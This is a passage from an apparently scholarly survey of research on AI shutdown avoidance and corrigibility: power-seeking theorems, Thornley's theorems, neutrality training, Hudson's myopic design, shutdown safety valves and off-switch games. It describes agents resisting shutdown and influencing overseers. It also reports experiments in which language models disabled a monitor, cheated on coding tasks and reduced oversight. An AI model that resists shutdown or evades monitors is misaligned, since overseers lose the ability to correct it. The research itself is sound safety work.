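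Turner and colleagues extend this argument to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. If the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first choice is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. For an agent that discounts later rewards, this result requires an exact match between futures, which is hard to find in practice. The result is broader for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. For any given state, most reward functions then favour not settling there permanently, as long as the agent could settle in others. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

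In these theorems, "most" refers to the ways a reward function's rewards can be reassigned among the states. For any reward function, among the arrangements that favour one of two choices over the other, at least half favour the choice that leads to more possible futures. This count gives each arrangement equal weight, so it does not measure the probability that a designer would write such a function or that training would produce one. Turner and colleagues note that some arrangements may be much more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward.

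They define the power of a state as the average value the agent could achieve from there across many reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the value of the best plan from state s, R(s) is the reward in s, and γ is the discount factor. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move once and then stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

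Power in this sense is the ability to achieve goals, and gaining it need not harm others. Seeking power is not always optimal, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving towards the more powerful state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

### Agents that do not plan perfectly

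Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if rearranging its settings, such as its reward function, can turn each choice of death into a choice of survival. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death.

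The theorem covers many decision rules, including some with no goal at all. One picks an ending at random and so survives two times out of three. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. The theorem does not cover a rule that always chooses death, because no setting changes its choice. It therefore describes how choices are spread across settings, not the motives behind them.

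Turner and Tadepalli use it to argue that the tendency grows with capability. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores dangerous rooms and collects items. DQN, an early deep-learning method, could not learn to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider. A better explorer stays in the first room for a key if the key is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leaves to fetch the sword if the designer swaps their values.

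By analogy, an agent that cannot work out how to avoid shutdown will not avoid it, whatever its reward. Once it can work out how, many rewards may lead it to do so. Turner and Tadepalli present this analogy as speculation. They also name cases where the results are no cause for concern, such as when an agent's goals match people's interests.

### Goals learned in training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, because training does not pick goals at random from every possible reward function. Several goals may meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's training equally well. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the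 end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on into states it never saw in training. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and it can reach a state and stay there forever. A reward of 1 per step in that state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once. Suppose the learned goal gives 5 for shutdown and 0.3 per step for the other state, and nothing else is worth more than 5. Staying in the other state is worth 3, so the agent shuts down.

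If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 50 and shutdown is worth 0.3, so the agent carries on. Training cannot rule out this second goal, because the agent visited neither state in training. If there are n states to which the agent can return often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training then favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

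Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that every goal that fits its training is equally likely. They also assume a finite world, a high discount factor, no way back to familiar states and no negative rewards.

The ban on negative rewards matters because, without it, an agent can prefer shutdown both before and after the swap. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −1 once, and the other state gives −2 per step. Carrying on is worth −20, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown is worth −2 and carrying on is worth −10, so it still shuts down. Like the ban, the model's choice to give the shutdown reward only once makes shutdown look worse, whereas Turner and colleagues let an agent collect that reward forever.

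### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley does not count goals. Thornley asks what an agent will do about its shutdown button if its preferences meet certain conditions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. In the basic case these actions are free and change only the probability of a press. The first theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
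2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would choose then.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects that it values equally.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

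Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and to get the button pressed if it prefers shutdown. For example, an agent that values continued running at 10 and shutdown at 4 will try to prevent the press.

| Action | Probability of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
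| Prevent a press | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Cause a press | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The agent prevents the button from being pressed. If the two values were swapped, causing a press would be worth 9.4. The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between continuing to run and shutting down. The theorem doesn't require numerical values like these, so it covers more agents than the results of Soares and colleagues, which concern expected-utility maximisers.

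Thornley's second theorem shows why it is hard to design an agent that makes fine distinctions but usually has no such preference. It keeps the conditions that preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them equally.

An agent whose job is to discover facts can have a short life or a long one, and discover between zero and five facts in either. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with three. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, at most six are ties, so the agent has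 a preference in at least 30. In many situations, it will care whether someone presses the shutdown button.

Thornley's third theorem shows that whether an agent cares enough to manipulate the shutdown button, which takes time and energy, depends on how patient the agent is. The theorem keeps the three conditions above and also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two lives if they bring the same results at each step and shutdown at the same time.

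Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which seems a modest amount of patience. Compare three possible lives:

- A: no facts today, 101 tomorrow, then shutdown.
- B: 50 facts today, none tomorrow, then shutdown.
- C: 50 facts today, then shutdown before tomorrow's work.

The agent prefers A to B. If an extra day without discoveries makes no difference to it, it is indifferent between B and C, so it must prefer A to C. So it would give up all 50 of today's facts to stay switched on tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more. An agent that prefers shutdown to a particular future will also make sacrifices to cause its own shutdown.

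Designers could make agents less patient, but that would also make them less useful, and people would have to ensure that manipulating the button always required a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. They could also train the agent to dislike manipulation, which would violate the third condition in the list. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. As with a ban on known forms of tampering, the agent may find a method that its training did not cover, such as building a decoy button. An aversion that was strong enough in training may also prove too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

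Thornley suggests asking, for each condition, whether a useful agent could do without it. Utility indifference drops the condition that preferences don't depend on which other options are available, and later designs drop completeness.

### Obedience and the expected-utility axioms

Turner has also argued that corrigible behaviour can violate the axioms of expected-utility theory, which require one consistent ranking of outcomes. For example, an agent might build either a bridge or a tunnel, depending on which its overseer asks for. If it cares only about what gets built, its choices imply that it prefers the bridge when asked for a bridge and the tunnel when asked for a tunnel, and no utility function over the two structures fits both choices.

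The agent can satisfy the axioms if its utility also depends on the request. For example, a requested bridge might be worth 10, a requested tunnel 6, and anything unrequested 0. The agent then obeys, but it gains 4 by persuading the overseer to ask for a bridge instead of a tunnel. Valuing both requested structures at 10 removes this incentive, but as with utility indifference, the designer then has to keep the values equal.

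The agent can also satisfy the axioms by treating the request as evidence of what serves people better, as in the off-switch game. The request then changes the agent's estimates but not its underlying ranking, so only some forms of obedience conflict with the axioms.

### Treating a request as evidence

Thorstad makes a similar reply to Thornley's first theorem. The agent in the theorem decides whether to interfere with the button before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something in the street but drops it when told to. A request should make the agent more worried about what will happen if it carries on.

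Suppose the request lowers the value of continuing to run from 10 to −50, while shutdown is still worth 4. With the same press probabilities, the expected value is −23 for leaving the button alone, −44.6 for preventing a press and −1.4 for causing one, so the agent now seeks shutdown. This is consistent with Thornley's theorem that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. Thorstad argues that an agent on the verge of a catastrophe may well prefer shutdown once someone objects.

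Whether the request has such a large effect depends on the agent's prior. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 if all is well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe. The overseer asks the agent to stop in 95% of dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 5% of safe ones.

| Agent's initial probability of catastrophe | Value of running on before the request | Value after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 6.6 | −50 |
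| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

The first agent would resist shutdown before the request and seek it afterwards, while the second would resist both times. The behaviour switches at an initial probability of about 1 in 3,200. The reply is stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary mistakes, because even a small doubt is enough when the possible loss is huge. But an agent that is wrongly confident that it is safe will still discount the warning.

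The reply also requires the agent to care about the harm. Thorstad acknowledges that someone could reject the reply by assuming that the agent is largely unconcerned with human preferences, but objects that Thornley gives no argument for such a strong assumption. An agent that only wants to make paperclips will value them just as much after learning that people are horrified, but will think someone is more likely to press the button. Suppose the overseer's request raises the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 if the agent does nothing, and the agent can still reduce it to 0.1. Leaving the button alone is now worth 4.6 instead of 7, so the request doubles the agent's gain from interfering, from 2.4 to 4.8.

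Thorstad adds that an agent that respects people's wishes would not be indifferent to manipulating the button after someone has asked it to stop. Such an agent violates Thornley's third condition without needing special training against manipulation. But an agent that only dislikes disobeying requests can still gain by preventing them, like the chatbot that steers the conversation. An agent that wants the information in a request has a reason to let people make it.

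Clark's *The Veto Variable* draws a related distinction between agents with settled goals and agents with uncertain ones. A settled agent thinks it has the right goal and is competent to pursue it, so it sees no benefit in being overruled. It treats human oversight as a risk to reduce, even if its goal is human welfare. An agent with that goal has no reason to destroy the people it wants to help, but it may have a reason to manage the few who can stop it. Under the conditions of the off-switch game, an agent that is truly uncertain about its goal has an incentive to preserve oversight instead. Thorstad's reply therefore works only if the agent is uncertain. Clark says researchers disagree about how common settled agents are.

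### Are all these goals equally likely?

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. Suppose you see an albino snake for the first time, and it is unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Thorstad points out that the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have already learned not to steal or to hurt animals. Trained agents also learn general features of situations, so their behaviour in new states depends on what they learned in old ones. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

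Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same objection to counting permutations. If someone values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two values favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have had the swapped values. If blackmail and murder are added as options, three-quarters of the arrangements favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

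The number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep forever. In the Pac-Man tree, death has the highest reward in a third of the arrangements. If ten dreams replace death, a dream has the highest reward in ten-twelfths of them. By the same reasoning, most reward functions now favour the harmless option.

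If one accepts this result, designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the dreams as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but it means giving up the assumption that an agent is equally likely to have any arrangement of rewards, which was used to derive a prediction about shutdown from the number of states.

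These objections leave the theorems intact but greatly weaken them as forecasts. They don't show that trained agents will accept shutdown. The agent in CoinRun generalised consistently, but to the wrong goal. An agent rewarded mostly for finishing tasks may learn to finish tasks in general, which could favour avoiding shutdown more strongly than an equal weighting of goals does. Thorstad replies that such failures mostly involve very simple systems, and that GPT-4o, when asked, refused to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. That answer shows that the model understands the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do while pursuing a goal of its own.

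Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is very different from seizing control of humanity. An agent that likes to keep its options open might want people around, because without them it would have fewer agents to interact with. This distinction matters more for arguments about existential risk than for corrigibility, since an agent that blocks its off switch is already incorrigible.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more mixed result by considering agents with randomly chosen desires. As Clark reports in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow found biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options later, but no reason to think an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that a goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent a reason to avoid early shutdown, whatever the distribution of goals. This reply establishes an incentive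 to avoid shutdown, but not how strong it is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the claim may be of limited help in predicting behaviour, though it is more reliable for agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

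## Designs that give up an assumption of the theorems, 2024 to 2026

Thornley's second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Other designs drop the agent's concern for the future or the rule that it must not cause its own shutdown.

### Comparing only lives of the same length

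Thornley's agent has a preference between two possible lives only if both end in shutdown after the same number of steps. For example, the agent that discovers facts prefers a long life with five facts to a long life with four, and a short life with three to a short life with two. It has no preference between any short life and any long one.

Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between a short life and a long one, however either is improved. If the agent instead valued the two lengths equally, one extra fact in the long life would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. No numerical utility can represent this lack of preference, because a short life would need the same score as both the long life with four facts and the long life with five, which have different scores.

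People have such preferences on a small scale. You might be torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, and stay torn if the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Enough raisins in the mint would settle your choice, but nothing settles the agent's choice between lengths.

Gaps like these in the agent's preferences may make it exploitable. Suppose it is due to have a long life with five facts. Someone offers to swap this for a short life with three, and then to swap that for a long life with four. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it may accept both and end up one fact worse off. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. A capable agent might see the danger and fill in its missing preferences, which would bring back its reason to care about shutdown.

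Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any long life that is worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers think this is irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on the past as well as on its current options. Thornley answers that a designer only needs such behaviour to be possible, which it clearly is. But the designer must then also train the agent to keep to its plans.

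### Why the agent would leave the button alone

Thornley takes lacking a preference to mean choosing at random. In a simple world, the agent therefore picks at random how long to run and then does the best it can within that time. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world would not resist shutdown half the time, as this might suggest, because it is never certain how long it will run. Its actions change only the probability of each running time, and every running time remains possible.

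Thornley then adds the condition that competent agents should not give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if they have no preference between the two. For example, if a wheel decides which free ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias it. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

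In Thornley's example, an agent that only wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it brings one more paperclip whether the shutdown comes early or late. The neutral agent doesn't need to care about people or doubt its own goal.

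Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one action is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. For these, Thornley uses a stronger condition, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the agent runs for length l. This is expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths taken out. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die.

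Hudson objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose the agent is 99.9% likely to shut down now, and preparing for later would lower its score by 1 if it shuts down and raise it by 2 if it survives. The two changes add up to a gain of 1, so the agent prepares, although on average it loses almost 1 by doing so.

Thornley also describes cases in which a neutral agent might block its shutdown. It might build a paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the best site, so people need several ways to stop it. It might also treat surviving as evidence of its own power. If surviving after resisting would indicate that it can make 10 paperclips later, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even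 better evidence of power, and feeble attempts usually fail. This is a guess about what the agent would believe, and the proof does not cover it.

The design also does not rule out sub-agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. The agent would probably have to run its own training process to make an equally capable version that is not neutral, and people could watch for this training.

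### A reward that penalises repetition

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always take the same action in the same situation. To train an agent to choose at random, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent collects coins on a small grid, where a button delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, but cannot see or remember how long its earlier runs lasted. In run i, its reward for a coin of value c is

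λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest total it could collect at that length. Dividing by m means that a longer run is not worth more just because it has better coins.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. An agent that has chosen the short run in all ten runs so far gets 0.59 times the basic reward for choosing it again, and 1.69 times the basic reward for switching. It can't alternate on purpose, because it doesn't remember what it chose. Over 32 runs, an agent that collects everything it can earns about 15.9 if it always chooses the same length, and about 32.7 on average if it chooses by tossing a fair coin. Thornley and his co-authors proved that any policy that maximises this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much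 as possible at each.

The agents are scored on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The simple agents of 2024 learned to be both useful and neutral, but they trained on a single grid.

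In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested the networks on 200 new ones.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, repetition penalty | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, repetition penalty | 0.742 | 0.769 |

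The agents with the ordinary reward were more useful on the training grids but less useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from overfitting to its training grids. The neutral agents were still far from choosing evenly between lengths. An agent with a neutrality of 0.75 would be choosing one length about 79% of the time if its odds were the same in every grid.

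Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, was also trained on similar choices described in words. After training, it chose the long run in 436 of 1,000 test cases and the short run in the rest, and always took the best coin available. In a separate test, a model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. A model trained with the ordinary reward did this 91% of the time. One trained with the repetition penalty did it 47% of the time, which is close to the rate for a model that had only learned to answer at random.

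A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* has a better test, with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models could accept a lower score at each length to make a late shutdown more likely. As in the paperclip example, this trade always raised the expected score. Before training, Qwen accepted the trade with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. After training, these figures were 0.30 and 0.23. Both ended well below 0.5, so the models had learned more than to choose at random. The share of questions on which accepting was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

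This is good evidence that the training carries over to a kind of choice the models had not practised. But the models are not neutral in Thornley's sense, because a neutral agent never gives up score to influence its shutdown. Llama also became less likely to influence its shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule. The models only answered multiple-choice questions, and nobody has yet shown that the training works in an agent that does long tasks with real tools.

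### The benefit of running longer

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up whatever they could achieve by running longer. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The agent can collect one coin in two steps or two coins in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time.

Suppose the first coin is worth 2 and the second is worth 4. The ordinary agent gets 6 and the neutral agent gets 4 on average. If the second coin is worth 1,000, they get 1,002 and 502, and the gap has no upper limit. Both agents still get the maximum usefulness score, because that measure compares a run only with other runs of the same length.

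Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent likewise ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure is not usefulness in the everyday sense. They chose it because an agent trained to collect the most coins overall would learn to prefer longer runs, and they expect agents with that preference to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that an agent outside the grids would take its chances of shutdown as given, rather than pick its lifespan at random, and would work well however long it runs, much as people who can't change the date of their death still save for next year. Cullen and colleagues rely on this argument but have not yet tested it.

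I think this answers only part of the objection.

A neutral agent that manages someone's savings will still invest for next year, but it won't give up anything today to make sure it is still running then, even if its owner would gain, so the owner has to arrange for it to keep running. This limitation is hard to avoid, because an agent that gives something up to run longer whenever it expects to do more good has a reason to resist an overseer who, in its view, stops it too soon.

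More broadly, Thorstad argues that this sacrifice is worthwhile only if shutdown resistance is a serious danger, which he thinks the theorems have not shown. Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a failsafe for agents that turn out to have the wrong goals. They expect it to be easier to train than good values, because the rule is simple and anyone can measure how long a run lasted, but they have not compared the two.

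### Predicting the future without caring about it

According to Thornley's third theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to influence their shutdown button, while impatient agents are less useful. Hudson tries to get round this by putting the patience into a prediction. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, but that reward is a forecast of long-run results:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts corrections

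R(s, a) = Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them

Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking action a in state s while refusing any correction. The bonus δ is a small positive number.

In Hudson's grid, suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button that disables shutdown requests subtracts 1 from the total, the chance of a request is one half, and δ is 0.5.

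| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

If the designer removes the option of refusing, the original agent presses the button first, since 9 is more than 5, while the transformed agent goes straight and accepts.

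In the proof, Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same under a guarantee that no correction would ever change its goal. An agent that would act differently under such a guarantee must be acting partly to influence corrections. The transformed reward already assumes that the agent refuses, so the guarantee changes nothing in the right-hand column, and the agent ignores all later rewards. Hudson also proves that the transformed agent does as well as the original until the first request arrives. This assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. People may treat a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects them to be more cooperative.

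In the first experiment, Hudson trained agents on a grid with five methods, 64 times each. The tile requested a shutdown 90% of the time. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of the runs, and none of the others did so in more than 10%, even with a large reward for accepting. Agents that could not refuse pressed the disabling button in 63% of the runs.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when a prompt described the transformed goal. But this prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mainly shows that the models can follow this unusual instruction. They still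 cheated about as often as before, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. This is how the design should work, since it leaves a bad goal in place and lets people correct it.

The short-sighted agent has no reason to prepare for a correction, because the forecast assumes that the agent will refuse every one. It may start a job that is dangerous to leave half-finished, even if its overseer is likely to stop it midway. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or block a shutdown as a side effect of something else.

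The forecast is also hard to learn. The agent has to predict what would happen if it refused, while its training teaches it not to refuse. Hudson suggests ignoring some of its acceptances early in training so that it sees what happens after a refusal. The design also needs an extra penalty for actions that create incorrigible sub-agents, and nobody has fully defined those actions. A trained network might also learn long-term goals anyway. Hudson considers short-sightedness at least as natural a default, but does not claim to know what a network will learn.

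### Agents that seek shutdown

An agent whose goal is to shut down has no reason to resist a shutdown request, but an agent with only that goal is useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 design of this kind, which heads for an inescapable shutdown state as soon as it can.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed making useful work a means to shutdown, so that an agent that seeks shutdown will do the work. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers this arrangement, in which people promise to switch the AI off once it has done a reasonable job, and adds one that needs no promise. In the second arrangement, the AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to do the job if it can't. A weak AI does the job because it can't reach the off switch, while an AI that is more capable than its designers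 expected reaches the switch and turns itself off.

Unlike designs that wait for a human request, the valve works even if the overseers fail to notice the danger, or notice it but don't want to lose a profitable system.

The obvious risk is that the AI provokes its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent might do harm so that its programmers would press the shutdown button. Conitzer adds that an AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first build other AIs to make sure it stays off. He proposes making a harmless route to shutdown easier than any harmful one.

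To do this, he puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and the rest of the world. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the inner one is weak, with an off switch just outside it. Any ability that would worry the designers should be enough for the AI to escape the inner sandbox. For example, if they worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a website that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can provide puzzles about what other people are thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person. An AI that could frighten or trick people into switching it off should then already have found the switch.

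Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would prevent anyone from ever building a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities:

- a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- people will test an AI with abilities between the two before they build the dangerous one;
- that AI will escape and press the switch immediately;
- people will then stop building stronger AIs.

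The conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions, which Conitzer calls strong and uses to show what could go wrong. The designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or the AI's abilities may jump past the point at which it should have been tested. An AI with a general habit of completing all its objectives may put off shutdown until it has finished the job. And each time an AI switches itself off, its owners will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until manipulating people becomes the easier way out.

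If an AI solves the puzzle only after years of good service, it may switch itself off when people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. He recommends the valve as an addition to other safety methods and has not tested it.

Even if making shutdown an AI's main goal worked, it would only help overseers shut the AI down. Overseers often want to repair an AI and keep using it, and an AI with that goal would have a reason to oppose a repair that keeps it running.

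## The off-switch game with private information and imperfect learners, 2024 to 2026

In the original off-switch game, the agent waits because the human knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. A capable agent may have information about the action that the human lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) gave both players private information. They found that the agent's best choice is sometimes to bypass the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

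### When each side knows something different

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent writes code for the job. The code is equally likely to work only on version 1.0 ("legacy") or only on version 2.0 ("modern"), and only the agent knows which. The agent can run the code, drop it, or wait for the person to allow or stop it. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows the value of running it.

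| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they stop it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so they allow it. The average payoff from always waiting is 1.

For legacy code, both answers are wrong. The person with version 1.0 blocks a gain of 3, and the person with version 2.0 allows a loss of 1. For an agent that knows its code is legacy, waiting is therefore worth −0.5 on average, while running the code at once is worth 1. For modern code, both answers are right, and waiting is worth 2.5. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and to wait with modern code, which is worth 1.75 on average. Requiring the agent always to wait would reduce this to 1.

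Garber and colleagues worry about the bypass even though the best plan, by definition, gives the person the highest expected payoff. They argue that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what people want, in which case the agent would be avoiding shutdown for the sake of an incomplete score. The overseer also can't easily tell this agent from one with bad goals, which would run code without asking too.

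### When deference returns

Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always wait without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, even when neither of them knows everything. If instead the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, the agent never needs to wait.

Communication can have the same effect. If the agent can report everything it has observed before they both choose, it can always wait. In the file example, it only has to report whether the code is legacy or modern. The person then stops the code whenever it doesn't match their system, and the average rises to 2. But if the person can report their version number, the agent can also reach an average of 2 by deciding alone. When both can communicate fully, waiting is optimal under the theorem but no better than acting alone, so a small penalty for asking would be enough to make the agent act alone.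 Nayebi adapts this game for an agent with a separate reward for keeping the switch usable.

A second example shows that the agent may wait less often as the human becomes better informed. This example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

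Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. They stop the code on versions 1.0 and 1.1, where it is worth −0.75 on average, and allow it on 2.0. The agent does best by always waiting, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If the person can see the whole number, they also allow the code on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. Allowing it is right for type B code but wrong for type A. The agent now runs type A code at once and waits only when it has type B code. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the agent waits half as often.

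More information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, much as in Good's theorem. But it makes new plans possible, and under the best of these the agent may wait more or less than before. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the agent waits less when it has less information, or when it can send more messages.

Most of these results still hold if the person ignores what the agent's decision to ask reveals about the code. The exception is that giving such a person better information can lower the payoff, so an agent could have an incentive to keep them less informed even though it shares their goals.

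Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. As agents become more capable, people are less likely to know everything their agents know, so deference will depend more on communication. The agent has to report honestly, and the human has to understand the report. In the model, the agent has a reason to be honest because both players have the same payoff, but a designer can't assume this about an agent that may need correcting.

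### Requests that carry information

In the file example, the agent asks only when its code is modern, so a person who knows the agent's plan can infer the type of code from the request. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) studied what happens when the human doesn't make this inference. The model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an agent learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. That game has no private information, but in Tong's version only the human knows what they value, and only the agent knows how good its proposal is.

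Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but the operator can't read them and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. By the operator's estimate, the grab is worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

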